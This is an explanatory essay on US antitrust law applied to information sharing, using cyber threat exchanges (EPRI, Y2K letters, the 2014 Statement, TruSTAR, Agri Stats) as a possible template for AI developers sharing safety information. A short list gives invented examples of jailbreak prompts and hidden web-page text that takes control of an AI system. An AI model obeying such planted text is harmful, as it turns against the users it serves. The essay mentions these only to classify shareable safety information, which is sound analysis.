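# Cyber threat intelligence sharing as an antitrust template for AI safety exchanges

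## Why antitrust law worries when rivals share information

In cyber threat intelligence sharing, companies tell one another about attacks on their computer systems, sharing details such as the code of a new virus, the internet address an attack came from, or a flaw in software that many of them run. The companies with the most useful information for each other are often direct competitors, and US antitrust law limits what competitors may arrange among themselves. In April 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that sharing technical threat information was unlikely to harm competition (the 2014 Statement), and in 2015 Congress included an antitrust exemption for it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 Act). Developers of AI models now want to exchange information about how people misuse their models and how the models misbehave, and some developers and legal scholars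 propose the cyber rules as a template. Whether the template fits depends on why shared information can harm competition.

### Agreements, and the two ways courts judge them

The most relevant statute is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890. It outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual.

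Section 1 reaches only agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of an AI developer that stops work on a dangerous model. Section 1 does not apply if the developer stops on its own, but a contract with its rivals under which all of them stop is an agreement to restrict output, which is about the worst kind. Courts have also refused to find a violation where a few large companies merely watch one another and follow each other's moves. But an arrangement to exchange information is itself an agreement, even if nobody promises anything about prices.

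Courts judge agreements between rivals in one of two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output are illegal per se, meaning that they are unlawful whatever their reasons or effects. Felstead points out that two developers who agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would risk per se condemnation, even if they did so to fund more safety research. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires courts to weigh an agreement's actual or likely effects on competition. The court compares the market with and without the agreement, and asks whether the agreement makes it easier or more attractive for the companies to raise prices or to cut output, quality or innovation.

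Information exchanges normally fall under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that exchanging data, even price data, can sometimes make markets more competitive. In lawsuits, an exchange usually serves as evidence of a hidden deal, such as a price-fixing conspiracy. More rarely, the government challenges the exchange for its own effects, without alleging a hidden deal.

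Safety benefits may not count for much in an antitrust analysis. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one of the antitrust experts questioned about AI safety cooperation replied that courts and agencies should not offset a loss of competition with benefits of another kind, and that the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it. If that is right, an important safety purpose would not justify an exchange that reduces competition.

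### How an exchange can raise prices without a deal

Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs each of them $6 a unit to make. One hundred customers each buy one unit a month from whichever company is cheaper, and they split evenly when the prices match. Both companies charge $10, so each sells 50 units and makes a monthly profit of $200.

Now one of them considers cutting its price to $9. Until its rival matches the cut, it sells all 100 units and earns $300 a month. After that, each company earns $150 a month. If the rival takes *t* months to respond, the price-cutter earns 300*t* + 150(12 − *t*) dollars over a year, or 1,800 + 150*t*. It would have earned $2,400 by leaving its price alone, so the cut pays only if the rival takes more than four months to respond.

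If the companies negotiate prices privately and word of a price cut spreads slowly, *t* might be six. The cut then earns $2,700, and customers get a lower price. But if the two companies send each other next month's price lists, the rival can match a cut at once, *t* falls to zero, and the cut would earn only $1,800. Neither company then lowers its price, and customers keep paying $10, even though the companies have promised each other nothing.

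Sharing planned prices also helps rivals raise them. If two companies sell the same product for $9, one that raises its price alone loses every customer. If they share their plans, it can list $10 for next month, see whether its rival also plans an increase, and withdraw its own if not. Sharing production plans can have a similar effect, since a company that knows its rival will make less next quarter can hold back its own supply with less fear of losing sales.

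By the same arithmetic, some data is much less useful for this. If companies share only six-month-old prices, *t* stays at six and cutting the price is still profitable. Averages hide which company cut its price, provided enough companies contribute. If one of ten equal-sized companies drops from $10 to $9, the average falls to $9.90, and the others can't tell which one it was. With only two companies, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own. Sharing a malware signature, a string of data that identifies a particular malicious program, doesn't change *t*, because each company can block the program without learning anything about what the other will charge.

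Sharing technical information can cause a second kind of harm. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing that explains a settlement, notes that an exchange may let companies see how an efficient rival produces its goods. That can help the weaker companies improve. It can also discourage everyone from investing in innovation, if competitors can copy an invention before the inventor has earned anything from it. In the example, a company that found a way to make the product for $4 would have little reason to pay for the research if its method reached the rival within a month. So being "technical" is not quite enough to make information harmless. A malware signature is harmless because it describes the attacker, not how the company that found it makes its own product.

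### The Agri Stats case

That filing comes from one of the rarer cases in which the government challenged the information exchange itself because of its effects. Agri Stats, a data company, collected prices, costs and output from the accounting systems of the largest US chicken, pork and turkey processors, and sold the figures back to them in detailed reports. Some reports were weekly, with data 6 to 13 days old. A processor could see how its price for each cut of meat compared with the national average, where it ranked (for example, fifth out of six), and how much more it would make by charging the average. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery stores and restaurants.

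The Department of Justice named four features that make an information exchange riskier. The information is competitively sensitive, meaning it bears on prices, costs, output or other choices that rivals could use to coordinate or compete less hard. It is also detailed down to the company or product, recent, and reliable, for instance because a trusted third party audits it. Another concern is asymmetry, where sellers have information that their customers lack.

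The economist who testified for the government found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the reports showed were low as they were to cut prices that the reports showed were high. According to the government's side, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% after pork processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices fell by up to 13.6%. Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases. The parties settled in May 2026, shortly before a trial that would have tested both claims. It would have been the first federal enforcement trial about information exchange in decades, according to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

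The proposed settlement sets rules to address these risk features. Agri Stats must stop reporting prices. Other data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflects production decisions must be at least 90 days old. Agri Stats must also replace most company-level figures with industry averages and let meat buyers purchase most of its reports. However, no fixed age makes data safe in every market. The Department of Justice observed that information several months old may still be current in a market where contracts renew once a year.

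Two of these features, reliability and open access, create difficulties for sharing safety information. A warning has to be reliable to be useful, but a third-party audit that makes a safety finding more reliable does the same for whatever the finding reveals about a rival's business. On open access, the acting head of the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division said in *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* that it is a significant red flag when companies withhold information from the market but share it with their closest competitors. People who share details of an unfixed security flaw do this with good reason, because publishing the flaw would help attackers.

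### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guide to enforcement. The Department of Justice can bring civil cases and is the only one of the four that can bring criminal ones. The FTC can bring civil cases, either in court or before its own administrative judge. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most antitrust suits.

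Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue, because those who win recover three times the damage suffered, plus attorneys' fees. In the example above, an extra dollar on 100 units a month comes to $1,200 over a year, so the two companies would owe $3,600 in damages. The FTC has explained that Congress meant this to give private parties enough reason to take on costly litigation and act as "private attorneys general". Agri Stats, for example, suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits, well before the government settled. A friendly Department of Justice therefore removes only part of the risk for an AI developer.

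### Forms of legal comfort, from weakest to strongest

Companies that want reassurance before they share something can look for it in four places. They differ mainly in whom they restrain.

| Form | Who can rely on it | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| General guidelines | Any group of competitors | Nobody; the agencies explain how they analyze agreements |
| Policy statement | Anyone who shares the kind of information it describes | Nobody formally, though an agency that sued would have to go against its own published view |
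| Business review letter | Only the companies that asked, and only for the plan they described | The Department of Justice, as a matter of present intention |
| Statutory exemption | Anyone who meets the statute's conditions | Government enforcers and private plaintiffs alike |

Only a statutory exemption stops a private suit. The other three may persuade a judge, but they do not bind one.

The FTC and the Department of Justice can also withdraw their guidelines. In 2023 they withdrew their health care statements, which had set out "safety zones" for sharing information, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and listed information and data sharing among the possible topics.

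A business review letter is the Department of Justice's published statement of whether it currently intends to challenge a specific proposed arrangement. Under the *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), the Department can still sue later, although as of that document it had never brought a criminal case against anyone who made full disclosure when requesting a letter. The program was inactive from 2021 until the Department reopened it in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Replies used to take three to six months, and the law firm expects that staff shortages may now make them slower.

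Asking the Department of Justice for a business review also means disclosing information. The Department's *What Is A Business Review?* describes an optional faster route, under which companies submit a sample of all the information they plan to exchange and describe any safeguards that keep one company's data from its competitors. The request and its supporting material later go into a public file, unless the company shows good cause for delay. This is a small burden for a company that wants to share virus signatures, but one that wants to share test results from an unreleased AI model might hesitate.

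An antitrust exemption is the surest protection for companies, but it is also the hardest to get. Almost none of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted one for AI safety. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That flexibility makes sense for the public, but it also means a company cannot rely on guidance for long.

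### What AI developers would share

AI safety information, as used here, covers what developers might share to reduce harm. It comes in five kinds, here with invented examples:

- Attack data: the wording of a prompt that tricks a model into giving instructions it should refuse to give.
- Vulnerabilities: a flaw that lets hidden text on a web page take control of an AI system that is reading the page.
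- Incidents: a report that a customer used a model to break into a hospital's network, and how the developer found out.
- Evaluation results: a finding that an unreleased model completes 60% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, where the previous model completed 20%.
- Safeguards: the design of a filter that blocks answers about making biological weapons, with its error rate.

The first example looks much like a virus signature. A rival learns from the fourth that a new model exists and roughly how much better it is. Felstead considers most safety collaboration unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but warns that a competitor with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer market-sensitive information from it. The filter design raises the copying problem if customers choose between models partly on safety.

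In the 2014 Statement, whose full title is *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the Department of Justice and the FTC distinguished technical threat data, such as malware signatures, from competitively sensitive information, such as business plans. Applying this distinction to AI safety exchanges requires deciding whether each item that AI developers propose to share is more like a malware signature or a business plan.

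## The electric power industry's exchange of 2000

The antitrust agencies had one earlier cyber case to rely on when they distinguished threat data from business plans in the 2014 Statement. On October 2, 2000, the Department of Justice sent a business review letter to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that develops technical solutions for the energy industry. EPRI wanted energy companies, including competitors, to tell one another about weaknesses in their computer systems. The Department saw no reason to object, and the agencies still considered its reasoning current in 2014.

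### What EPRI proposed to share

By 2000, energy companies depended on computers linked to their suppliers, customers and rivals, so an intruder could cause damage without going near a power plant. A presidential commission had concluded in 1997 that sharing information within industries was the quickest and most efficient protection. EPRI's program began in 2000 and focused on the systems that monitor and operate plants and transmission lines. Its technical manager, Joe Weiss, explained in InfoSec News' *EPRI Initiative Helps Address Electronic Security Risks* (2001) that nobody had designed industry's operating systems with electronic security in mind.

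According to the Department of Justice (2000), members would exchange two main types of information, and might later add another:

- Best practices for security programs: how to look for vulnerabilities, stress-test defenses, repel an intrusion, and restore essential functions after a successful attack.
- Vulnerabilities in particular products: the results of security tests on equipment and software that members used, possible fixes, and any problems with those fixes.
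- Possibly, at a later stage, real-time information about threats and attacks, from members, governments, other industries and security experts.

If a utility found that one of its control units accepted commands from anyone who dialed its phone number, it could use the program to warn other utilities that had the same unit. The manufacturer would also learn of the flaw, and its fix would normally go to all the members. EPRI thought these exchanges might eventually produce common security specifications for future equipment, which it would give to every affected manufacturer.

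### The safeguards and the innovation condition

EPRI promised to admit any company that directly produced, transmitted or distributed energy, on equal terms. Equipment makers and security firms could join as "Affiliates". Members could exchange only information that related directly to physical security or cybersecurity. They could not discuss specific equipment prices, or reveal their own prices, capacity or future plans. Neither EPRI nor its members would recommend for or against any manufacturer's products, and each member would decide alone what to buy and how much security risk to accept.

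Some of these rules protect competition among the companies that sell equipment to utilities. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Antitrust Division Approves Securities Industry Y2K Plan* (1998) explains the worries behind similar rules. Customers who meet to compare suppliers might agree to boycott one of them. Suppliers might also use a shared customer as a "conduit" by telling it their prices and expecting it to pass them on to the other suppliers. EPRI promised that its program would not serve as a conduit for negotiations among vendors.

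In a few sentences of analysis for the Department, Joel Klein, who headed the Antitrust Division, wrote that the exchange did not appear to restrict competition in any of the energy-related markets where members operated. He added that it might even help competition if members spent less on security and passed the savings on to consumers. For example, if ten utilities use the same control unit and a thorough security test costs $100,000, they will spend $1 million if each tests it separately. If one of them tests the unit and shares the results, they save $900,000 in total, and none of them learns what another plans to charge for electricity.

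Klein's approval was conditional on the information staying within physical security and cybersecurity, and on members observing the proposed bans on discussing price, purchasing and "future product innovation". Without the ban on discussing innovation, for example, equipment makers could tell one another which security features they planned for next year's models, and each would then know which features it could leave out without losing customers.

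Klein did not define "future product innovation". The closest promise in the Department's summary of EPRI's commitments was the ban on exchanging future plans. The condition cannot forbid all discussion of future equipment, because the Department knew that the exchange might lead to common security specifications. Presumably, buyers may discuss what they need, but manufacturers may not tell one another what they plan to build.

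### Why this was an easy case

The competing members sold electricity. Households don't choose a supplier based on the security of its control systems, so security was one of a utility's costs, like insurance or maintenance. Utilities could help one another with security and still compete on everything their customers cared about.

The flaws were also mostly in equipment made by suppliers, not by the utilities themselves. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported in 2001 that very few suppliers of utility equipment, software or databases had dealt with electronic security at all. A utility that reported a flaw was therefore mostly describing its supplier's product. Its rivals might learn which control units it used, but they would learn little about its prices or how much electricity it planned to generate.

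The innovation condition restricted the utilities very little, for the same reason. They needed to repair equipment that was already running, and they could do this without discussing anyone's future products.

### When the flaws are in the members' own products

AI developers who share vulnerabilities are more like the equipment makers, because the models involved are often their own products. Felstead lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *FMF Information Sharing* page, the Forum's exchange covers flaws in frontier AI models, threats to those models, and "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

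Not every report is a problem, though. A developer that learns of a flaw in a rival's model may compete harder, for example by advertising that its own model resists the attack. Antitrust law protects competition, so the embarrassment this causes the company that reported the flaw is not an antitrust harm.

Sharing a flaw becomes a problem when it reveals a developer's commercial plans. Suppose a developer warns a rival that its own next model keeps helping testers write malware and will take three months to fix. The rival had planned to cut its prices before that model came out. It can now wait three months, while its customers keep paying the old price. Even if the warning was accurate, useful and sent in good faith, it disclosed a release date. A utility that reported a faulty control unit disclosed nothing comparable about the electricity it sold.

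Security is also part of what AI developers sell. A bank that wants a model to read its customers' emails may pay more for one that resists hidden instructions in them. Developers can therefore profit from building better safeguards than their rivals, and they may invest less if they must share each new design. EPRI's members faced less of this problem, because a utility didn't sell its security methods to electricity customers.

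The rule that each member sets its own level of risk matters more for the same reason. If utilities had agreed on a common level of security, they would have fixed one of their costs. If AI developers agreed on how strict their safeguards should be, they would jointly set something that customers compare when choosing a model. Developers can avoid this by sharing what they know about an attack and then deciding separately how to respond.

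AI developers could easily adopt EPRI's ban on exchanging prices, since nobody needs to know a price to block an attack. The innovation condition would be much harder to adopt, because a warning about a dangerous ability is most useful before the model is on sale, when that ability is also a feature of a future product. If AI developers copied EPRI's rules word for word, they could share a trick that defeats a released model's safeguards, but they might not be able to say what their next model can do, even if that was the danger. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) similarly expects more antitrust uncertainty where developers need access to one another's unreleased models and proprietary safety research.

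Another difference is that EPRI admitted every company directly involved in supplying energy, so every utility could get the same warnings as its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a company to prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, show a record of safety work, and commit to at least three years of financial support. A small developer may not qualify, even though the same attacks may work on its models. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced plans to try sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies. One argument for keeping the group small is security, since each new member could leak a working attack. EPRI chose open membership even though it faced the same risk with unfixed flaws in power equipment.

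### The Year 2000 letters

The Department had already approved similar exchanges in 1998, when companies were preparing for the Year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and on January 1, 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. In the power industry, the Year 2000 work overlapped with EPRI's security work. Joseph Giitter, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, met EPRI staff a month before the EPRI letter. Giitter (2000) wrote in *Summary of September 6, 2000 Drop In Meeting with EPRI* that one main focus of EPRI's security work was essentially the same systems that the industry had checked for Year 2000 problems.

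In July 1998, Klein approved a plan from the Securities Industry Association, which represented nearly 800 securities firms. The firms wanted to survey about 35 important software and data suppliers and share their own test results for the suppliers' products. As with EPRI, the companies sharing information were customers of the companies with the flawed products. The securities firms agreed not to exchange prices, make recommendations or make joint purchasing decisions. If they showed test results to a supplier, it would see only those for its own products.

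That last rule would be awkward for AI developers. If they could see only the flaws in their own models, they would learn nothing from an attack on a rival's model, even one that also worked on theirs.

Klein also considered competition among the suppliers, which makes this letter the closest of the three to the AI developers' situation. In the Department of Justice's *Response To Securities Industry Association's Request For Business Review Letter* (1998), he conceded that some of the information could have "some strategic impact in vendor rivalry". This did not worry him, because suppliers seemed likely to advertise such information rather than keep it secret. A software company would want its customers to know that its product was ready for 2000.

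Klein's reasoning sorts some AI safety information fairly well. Developers often publish test results for a model when they release it, so sharing those results with a rival adds little. They usually don't advertise the abilities of a model that is still in training. The reasoning works less well for an unfixed vulnerability. A developer hides it mainly from attackers, so the secrecy is weak evidence of whether a rival could use the information to compete less hard.

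The second letter, in August 1998, went to the National Association of Manufacturers, which had nearly 14,000 member companies. The association planned a public web directory with links to each company's Year 2000 information. Companies could tell both customers and competitors which of their products would fail. So there was a precedent for companies telling rivals about flaws in their own products. But AI developers can't be as open about a working attack, because publishing one could help criminals, which publishing a date error doesn't normally do.

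In its request, the National Association of Manufacturers (1998) called Year 2000 work a data processing problem that should have no bearing on price, quality or service. It also admitted that its plan did not ban sharing prices, and that it could not be certain companies would obey such a ban. Klein replied that the Department of Justice (1998) would be concerned if companies used a Year 2000 program as a "guise" for exchanging prices or other competitively sensitive information, agreeing not to compete for particular business, or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers. He added that a good-faith effort to fix the problem required none of these.

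A pretext was easy to recognize in 1998. Programmers don't need a competitor's price list to correct a date, so the Department had good reason to be suspicious if they exchanged one. An AI developer acting in good faith may have to reveal competitively sensitive information, because the danger it is warning about is something its next model can do. The same sentence could then appear in an honest warning or in a disguised exchange of product plans. To tell them apart, an enforcer would have to consider factors such as who received the warning, how much detail it contained, and what the recipient did next.

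### How far the letter protects anyone

Like any business review letter, the EPRI letter covered only the parties that requested it and stated only the Department's intentions at the time. Klein relied on EPRI's description of a program that was just starting, and the Department reserved the right to sue if the exchange proved anticompetitive in purpose or effect. An AI developer can cite Klein's reasoning, but it would need its own letter to get even this limited assurance.

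Companies saw these weaknesses in 1998. According to FindLaw, some people thought the July letter to the securities firms did not reassure businesses enough and that businesses needed legislation. Congress then passed a temporary antitrust exemption for work on the Year 2000 problem. It covered conduct and agreements after October 19, 1998 and before July 14, 2001. Its limits were much like those in Klein's August warning. FindLaw reported that it did not apply to agreements to boycott anyone, divide up a market, or fix prices or output.

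## The 2014 policy statement and its first application

By 2014 the Department of Justice had reviewed only one plan for sharing cyber threat information, the EPRI program. Lawyers were still warning companies in other industries that exchanging information with competitors could raise antitrust problems, and some companies held back. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, cited a survey in which more than a quarter of IT professionals gave "anti-competitive concerns" as a central reason for staying out of sharing programs.

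On April 10, 2014, the two antitrust agencies responded with the 2014 Statement, which explained in nine pages why they did not consider antitrust law a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Bill Baer, the head of the Department's Antitrust Division, was blunter with reporters that day. In *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, he called the issue an "antitrust no-brainer" and said companies were "okay" as long as they avoided competitive subjects such as pricing and output.

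### The argument in three steps

In their 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission applied the rule of reason to cyber threat information, as they do to any exchange between competitors. Under this method, they consider why the companies want to share, how much competitively sensitive information would reach competitors, and what safeguards would keep that information out of the exchange. If harm still seems likely, they look in more depth at whether the benefits outweigh it.

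The first step is to consider the purpose of the sharing. The agencies wrote that companies that share threat information are "virtually always" trying to protect their networks and deter attacks, and this purpose carries weight under the rule of reason.

The agencies next considered the information itself, which they described as typically very technical. Their examples included malicious web addresses, the email addresses that attackers use, and file hashes. A hash is a short string of characters, computed from a file, that identifies that exact file. If a bank receives an email with an infected PDF, its security team can compute the file's hash and send it to other banks, whose mail filters can then delete the same file on arrival. The other banks learn that someone attacked a competitor, but they learn nothing about its mortgage rates. The agencies concluded that such data is very different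 from current or future prices, output or business plans.

The third step is about effects. Cyber threat information is a limited category, and the agencies thought sharing it was unlikely to make companies more able or willing to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation.

The outcome depends mostly on the second step. If the shared information contains nothing about prices, output or plans, companies can't easily use it to coordinate, so the third step largely follows from the second. The good purpose then has very little harm to outweigh. But if the information does reveal something sensitive, the first step isn't enough to settle the matter, and the agencies would have to weigh the benefit against the harm.

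### The qualifiers

The agencies concluded that "properly designed" sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, but they did not define the phrase. Elsewhere in the Statement, they mentioned appropriate safeguards against disclosing sensitive information, and they noted in a footnote that many companies have antitrust compliance programs. A company therefore has to judge for itself whether its exchange is properly designed.

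The agencies also wrote that harm appeared unlikely "in the abstract", and that this kind of analysis is "intensely fact-driven". They had assessed a type of information without looking at a particular group of companies in a particular market. The only arrangement they could cite was EPRI's, whose members competed to sell electricity, not security. The Congressional Research Service took this dependence on facts to mean that the government might be unable to give definitive answers about sharing arrangements.

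In the Statement's last footnote, the agencies echoed Klein's 1998 warning about exchanges that serve as a cover for fixing prices or otherwise limiting competition. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that genuine security work could also raise antitrust problems. Competitors might agree to adopt the same security practices and pass the cost on to their customers, and a court might condemn that agreement per se. For example, if ten banks each spend $5 per customer on a safer login system and agree to add a $5 fee, they have fixed part of their price, even though the system works and every bank needed it. A group might also try to weaken a competitor by shutting it out of the exchange.

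The 2014 Statement covers neither of these, because the agencies addressed information sharing between companies and did not approve agreements about what to do next.

Baer's summary left out most of the qualifiers. The agencies had written that properly designed sharing was "not likely" to raise concerns, but Baer told reporters that companies who shared this way "will not run afoul of the antitrust laws". He also shortened the condition at first, mentioning only competitive information "such as pricing and output". Later in the same remarks, he said that the EPRI letter had also ruled out discussing purchasing and future product innovation. Only this longer list suggests that an AI developer should not reveal a release date, which is neither a price nor a quantity.

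### General rules and facts about cyber data

The agencies noted that their framework applies in every industry, but their conclusion about cyber sharing also depends on several facts about cyber data that may not be true of other kinds of information.

| Premise of the 2014 Statement | Kind of premise | Does it hold for AI safety information? |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies typically judge information exchanges under the rule of reason | General rule | Yes |
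| Information on prices, output, costs or strategy is riskier than other information, and current or future plans are riskier than history | General rule | Yes |
| Safeguards lower the risk | General rule | Yes |
| Companies share in order to protect networks | Fact about cyber sharing | Probably, though they may also want to protect their sales |
| The information is very technical, and unlike prices or business plans | Fact about cyber data | For some items |
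| The information covers a limited category | Fact about cyber data | Doubtful, since it ranges from single prompts to the design of safeguards |

The agencies cited no survey or economic study for the facts about cyber sharing, but they hardly needed one for their main examples. A hash in one common format is always 64 characters long, which is too short to hold a business plan. Computers can exchange hashes automatically, without the companies' employees talking to each other.

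But the agencies' definition of cyber threat information was broader than this. It also included incident reports, which are prose and can contain almost anything. Some of the sharing the Statement covers is therefore riskier than its best examples. This matters for AI because much of what developers would tell one another about dangerous behavior in their models would also be in prose.

### When "technical" is the wrong test

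The antitrust concern is whether information is competitively sensitive. "Technical" is a proxy for information that is not, and the Department of Justice had used it before. In 1993, in another favorable business review letter, it noted that the participants in a joint venture would exchange information "solely of a technical nature". The proxy is convenient because a security engineer can recognize technical data without knowing any antitrust law, and it works well when the data describes the attacker.

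Technical threat data can reveal competitive information when it describes the company that was attacked. Suppose a steelmaker reports that malware shut down two of its three furnaces and that repairs will take six weeks. The report is accurate and technical, and it is meant to protect other steelmakers. But they also learn from it that a competitor will produce much less steel for six weeks, so they can raise their prices with less fear of losing customers. A cloud computing company might similarly reveal its capacity by reporting how much hostile traffic it took to overwhelm its servers.

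In both cases, the company can leave out the sensitive details and still share most of the useful information. The steelmaker can share the malware's hash and how it got in without describing its furnaces. AI developers can sometimes do the same. If hidden text on a web page can take control of a model, a developer can share the text without saying which of its models failed or when the next one will come out.

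An evaluation result is harder to separate in this way, because the warning is a description of what the model can do. A developer could share the test without the score, which would help others look for the same danger in their own models but would not tell them that anyone had found it.

Information can also be harmless to competition without being technical. Advice on training employees to recognize a fraudulent email isn't very technical, but a competitor can't use it to set prices. The Statement's third step offers a more direct test, which is whether the recipient could use the information to raise its price or to offer less output, quality, service or innovation. A file hash is very unlikely to have that effect, but a competitor's score on an unreleased model might, because a developer that learns it is comfortably ahead could postpone an expensive improvement.

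This test is narrower than asking whether information is valuable to a competitor. In *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, the Congressional Research Service observed that companies sometimes keep threat information to themselves because sharing it would benefit their competitors. But helping competitors this way isn't usually an antitrust problem. A bank that avoids an attack because of a competitor's warning has more money and time to compete.

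### The TruSTAR letter

CyberPoint International, a private firm that sold security products and services, was the first to test the Statement. It asked the Department of Justice to review a platform called TruSTAR, short for True Security Through Anonymous Reporting. Baer sent the Department's favorable reply on October 2, 2014.

TruSTAR was for companies that had experienced an attempted or successful cyberattack and were willing to tell others about it. According to the Department of Justice (2014), their reports would cover the attackers, the targets, the context of the threat, and possible remedies. The platform would distribute each report to its members, who could ask the sender follow-up questions and discuss threats and responses in a forum.

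In AIwire's *Startup TruStar Platform Lets Enterprises Anonymously Share Security Breaches* (2015), Patrick Coughlin, TruSTAR's chief operating officer, explained how the platform kept members anonymous. Software removed anything from a report that pointed to the sender, who then checked the result before submitting it. An authentication protocol confirmed that the report came from a member without revealing which one, even to TruSTAR. The only thing other members learned about the sender was its sector. The platform then compared the report with earlier ones and with public information within seconds.

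CyberPoint designed this mainly for reasons other than antitrust. In SiliconANGLE's *Fighting fire with fire* (2015), Paul Kurtz, a co-founder of TruSTAR, listed fears of government regulation, bad publicity and the theft of intellectual property. Banks, for instance, did not want to attract more regulation by admitting to security problems. Every new report was anonymous, though members could choose to reveal themselves once they started working together.

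Before joining, a company had to certify that it would not exchange competitively sensitive information "or otherwise attempt price or other coordination". The certification's examples of such information were recent, current and future prices, cost data and output levels (National Law Review, *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements*, 2014). Unlike EPRI's rules, it did not list future product innovation. This omission made little difference to a bank or retailer reporting malware, but an AI developer that copied the wording would have to work out for itself whether "competitively sensitive" covered the abilities of its next model.

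The Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews, 2008-2015* gives three reasons why the Department thought TruSTAR's platform was unlikely to cause harm. The purpose and nature of the arrangement did not suggest any harm to competition or consumers. The information was highly technical and unlikely to lead to coordination, a point for which the Department cited the 2014 Statement. TruSTAR had adequate safeguards against exchanging competitively sensitive information. The Department also expected the platform to improve security and reduce its cost.

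Safeguards had thus become more prominent. In the Statement, the agencies discussed them as part of their general method, but not as one of the three steps in the analysis of cyber threats. In the TruSTAR letter, they were one of the three reasons for approval. Fagan and Dantiki, two lawyers who analyzed the letter the following week, also noted that any company in good standing could join, that members in the same sector would be treated equally, and that members could send each other encrypted messages. They did not think any one of these features was decisive.

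It also helped that TruSTAR's members would come from many industries. A hospital does not compete with an airline, so it could not use a report of an attack on the airline to coordinate prices. In an exchange among AI developers, nearly every recipient would be a direct competitor of the sender.

TruSTAR's anonymity also made its main promise harder to enforce. If a member posted its planned prices in breach of the certification, the other members would see them, but they and the platform's operator might not know whom to expel. The software that removed identifying details might catch an obvious case, but it would have more trouble with an AI safety report that revealed a release date by describing a test schedule.

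### Anonymity among 500 members and among five

Anonymity protects the sender of a report only if the report could have come from many members. In an exchange with 500 members, a recipient with no other information has a 0.2% chance of guessing which of the 499 others sent a report. In an exchange with five AI developers, that chance is 25%.

Technical details make the difference more important. Suppose a report mentions that the attack exploited a model's long-term memory of its users. The recipient knows that one competitor relies heavily on this feature, and judges that the detail is nine times as likely to appear in a report from that company as in one from any other member. In the group of five, the suspect has a weight of 9 and the other three candidates have a weight of 1 each, so the chance that the suspect sent the report is 9 out of 12, or 75%. In the group of 500, it is 9 out of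 507, or 1.8%. A second, independent detail of the same strength would raise the suspect's weight to 81.

| Members | Chance of identifying the sender with no detail | With one telling detail | With two telling details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 12 | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 96% |

A detail that fits only one company identifies it in a group of any size, but much weaker clues are enough in a group of five.

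The row for 12 members is close to TruSTAR's size soon after its launch. SiliconANGLE reported that about a dozen Fortune 500 companies had joined by August 2015. The sector label on each report would have made the sender easier to identify. If three of the twelve members were banks, a bank that received a report from its own sector would know that one of the other two had sent it.

Identifying the sender of a malware hash matters little to antitrust law, because the hash would be harmless even with the sender's name attached. It matters much more when a report describes a developer's own model. A statement that "one member's next model" can find and exploit software flaws gives a competitor a vague warning if it could be about any of 500 companies, but if it is almost certainly about one of them, the competitor has learned something about that company's next product.

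Five developers could ask an independent organization to rewrite their reports to remove clues about who sent them, but the details that identify a source are often the ones that engineers need. The organization could also hold reports and release several together, which would hide who had sent each one but delay the warnings. When TruSTAR launched, AIwire cited a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that 75% of attacks spread from the first victim to the second within 24 hours.

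Lawyers' usual precautions for exchanging business data don't solve the problem either. The law firm Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) recommends that data be at least three months old, that it come from at least five participants, none supplying more than 25% of it, and that the exchange publish only aggregate figures. Five AI developers would just meet the minimum number, provided none contributed much more than the others. But a three-month-old warning about an active attack is nearly useless, and the average of five file hashes is meaningless. These precautions suit surveys of prices and wages. Threat sharing needs recent, specific information, so its legal safety has to depend on what the information is about.

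### What remains after the withdrawals

Venable's thresholds match the "safety zone" for price and cost surveys in the agencies' 1996 health care statements. In the 2014 Statement, the agencies relied most heavily on their 2000 guidelines for collaboration between competitors, but they also cited the health care statements and their 1995 guidelines on licensing intellectual property. None of the three documents is still in effect.

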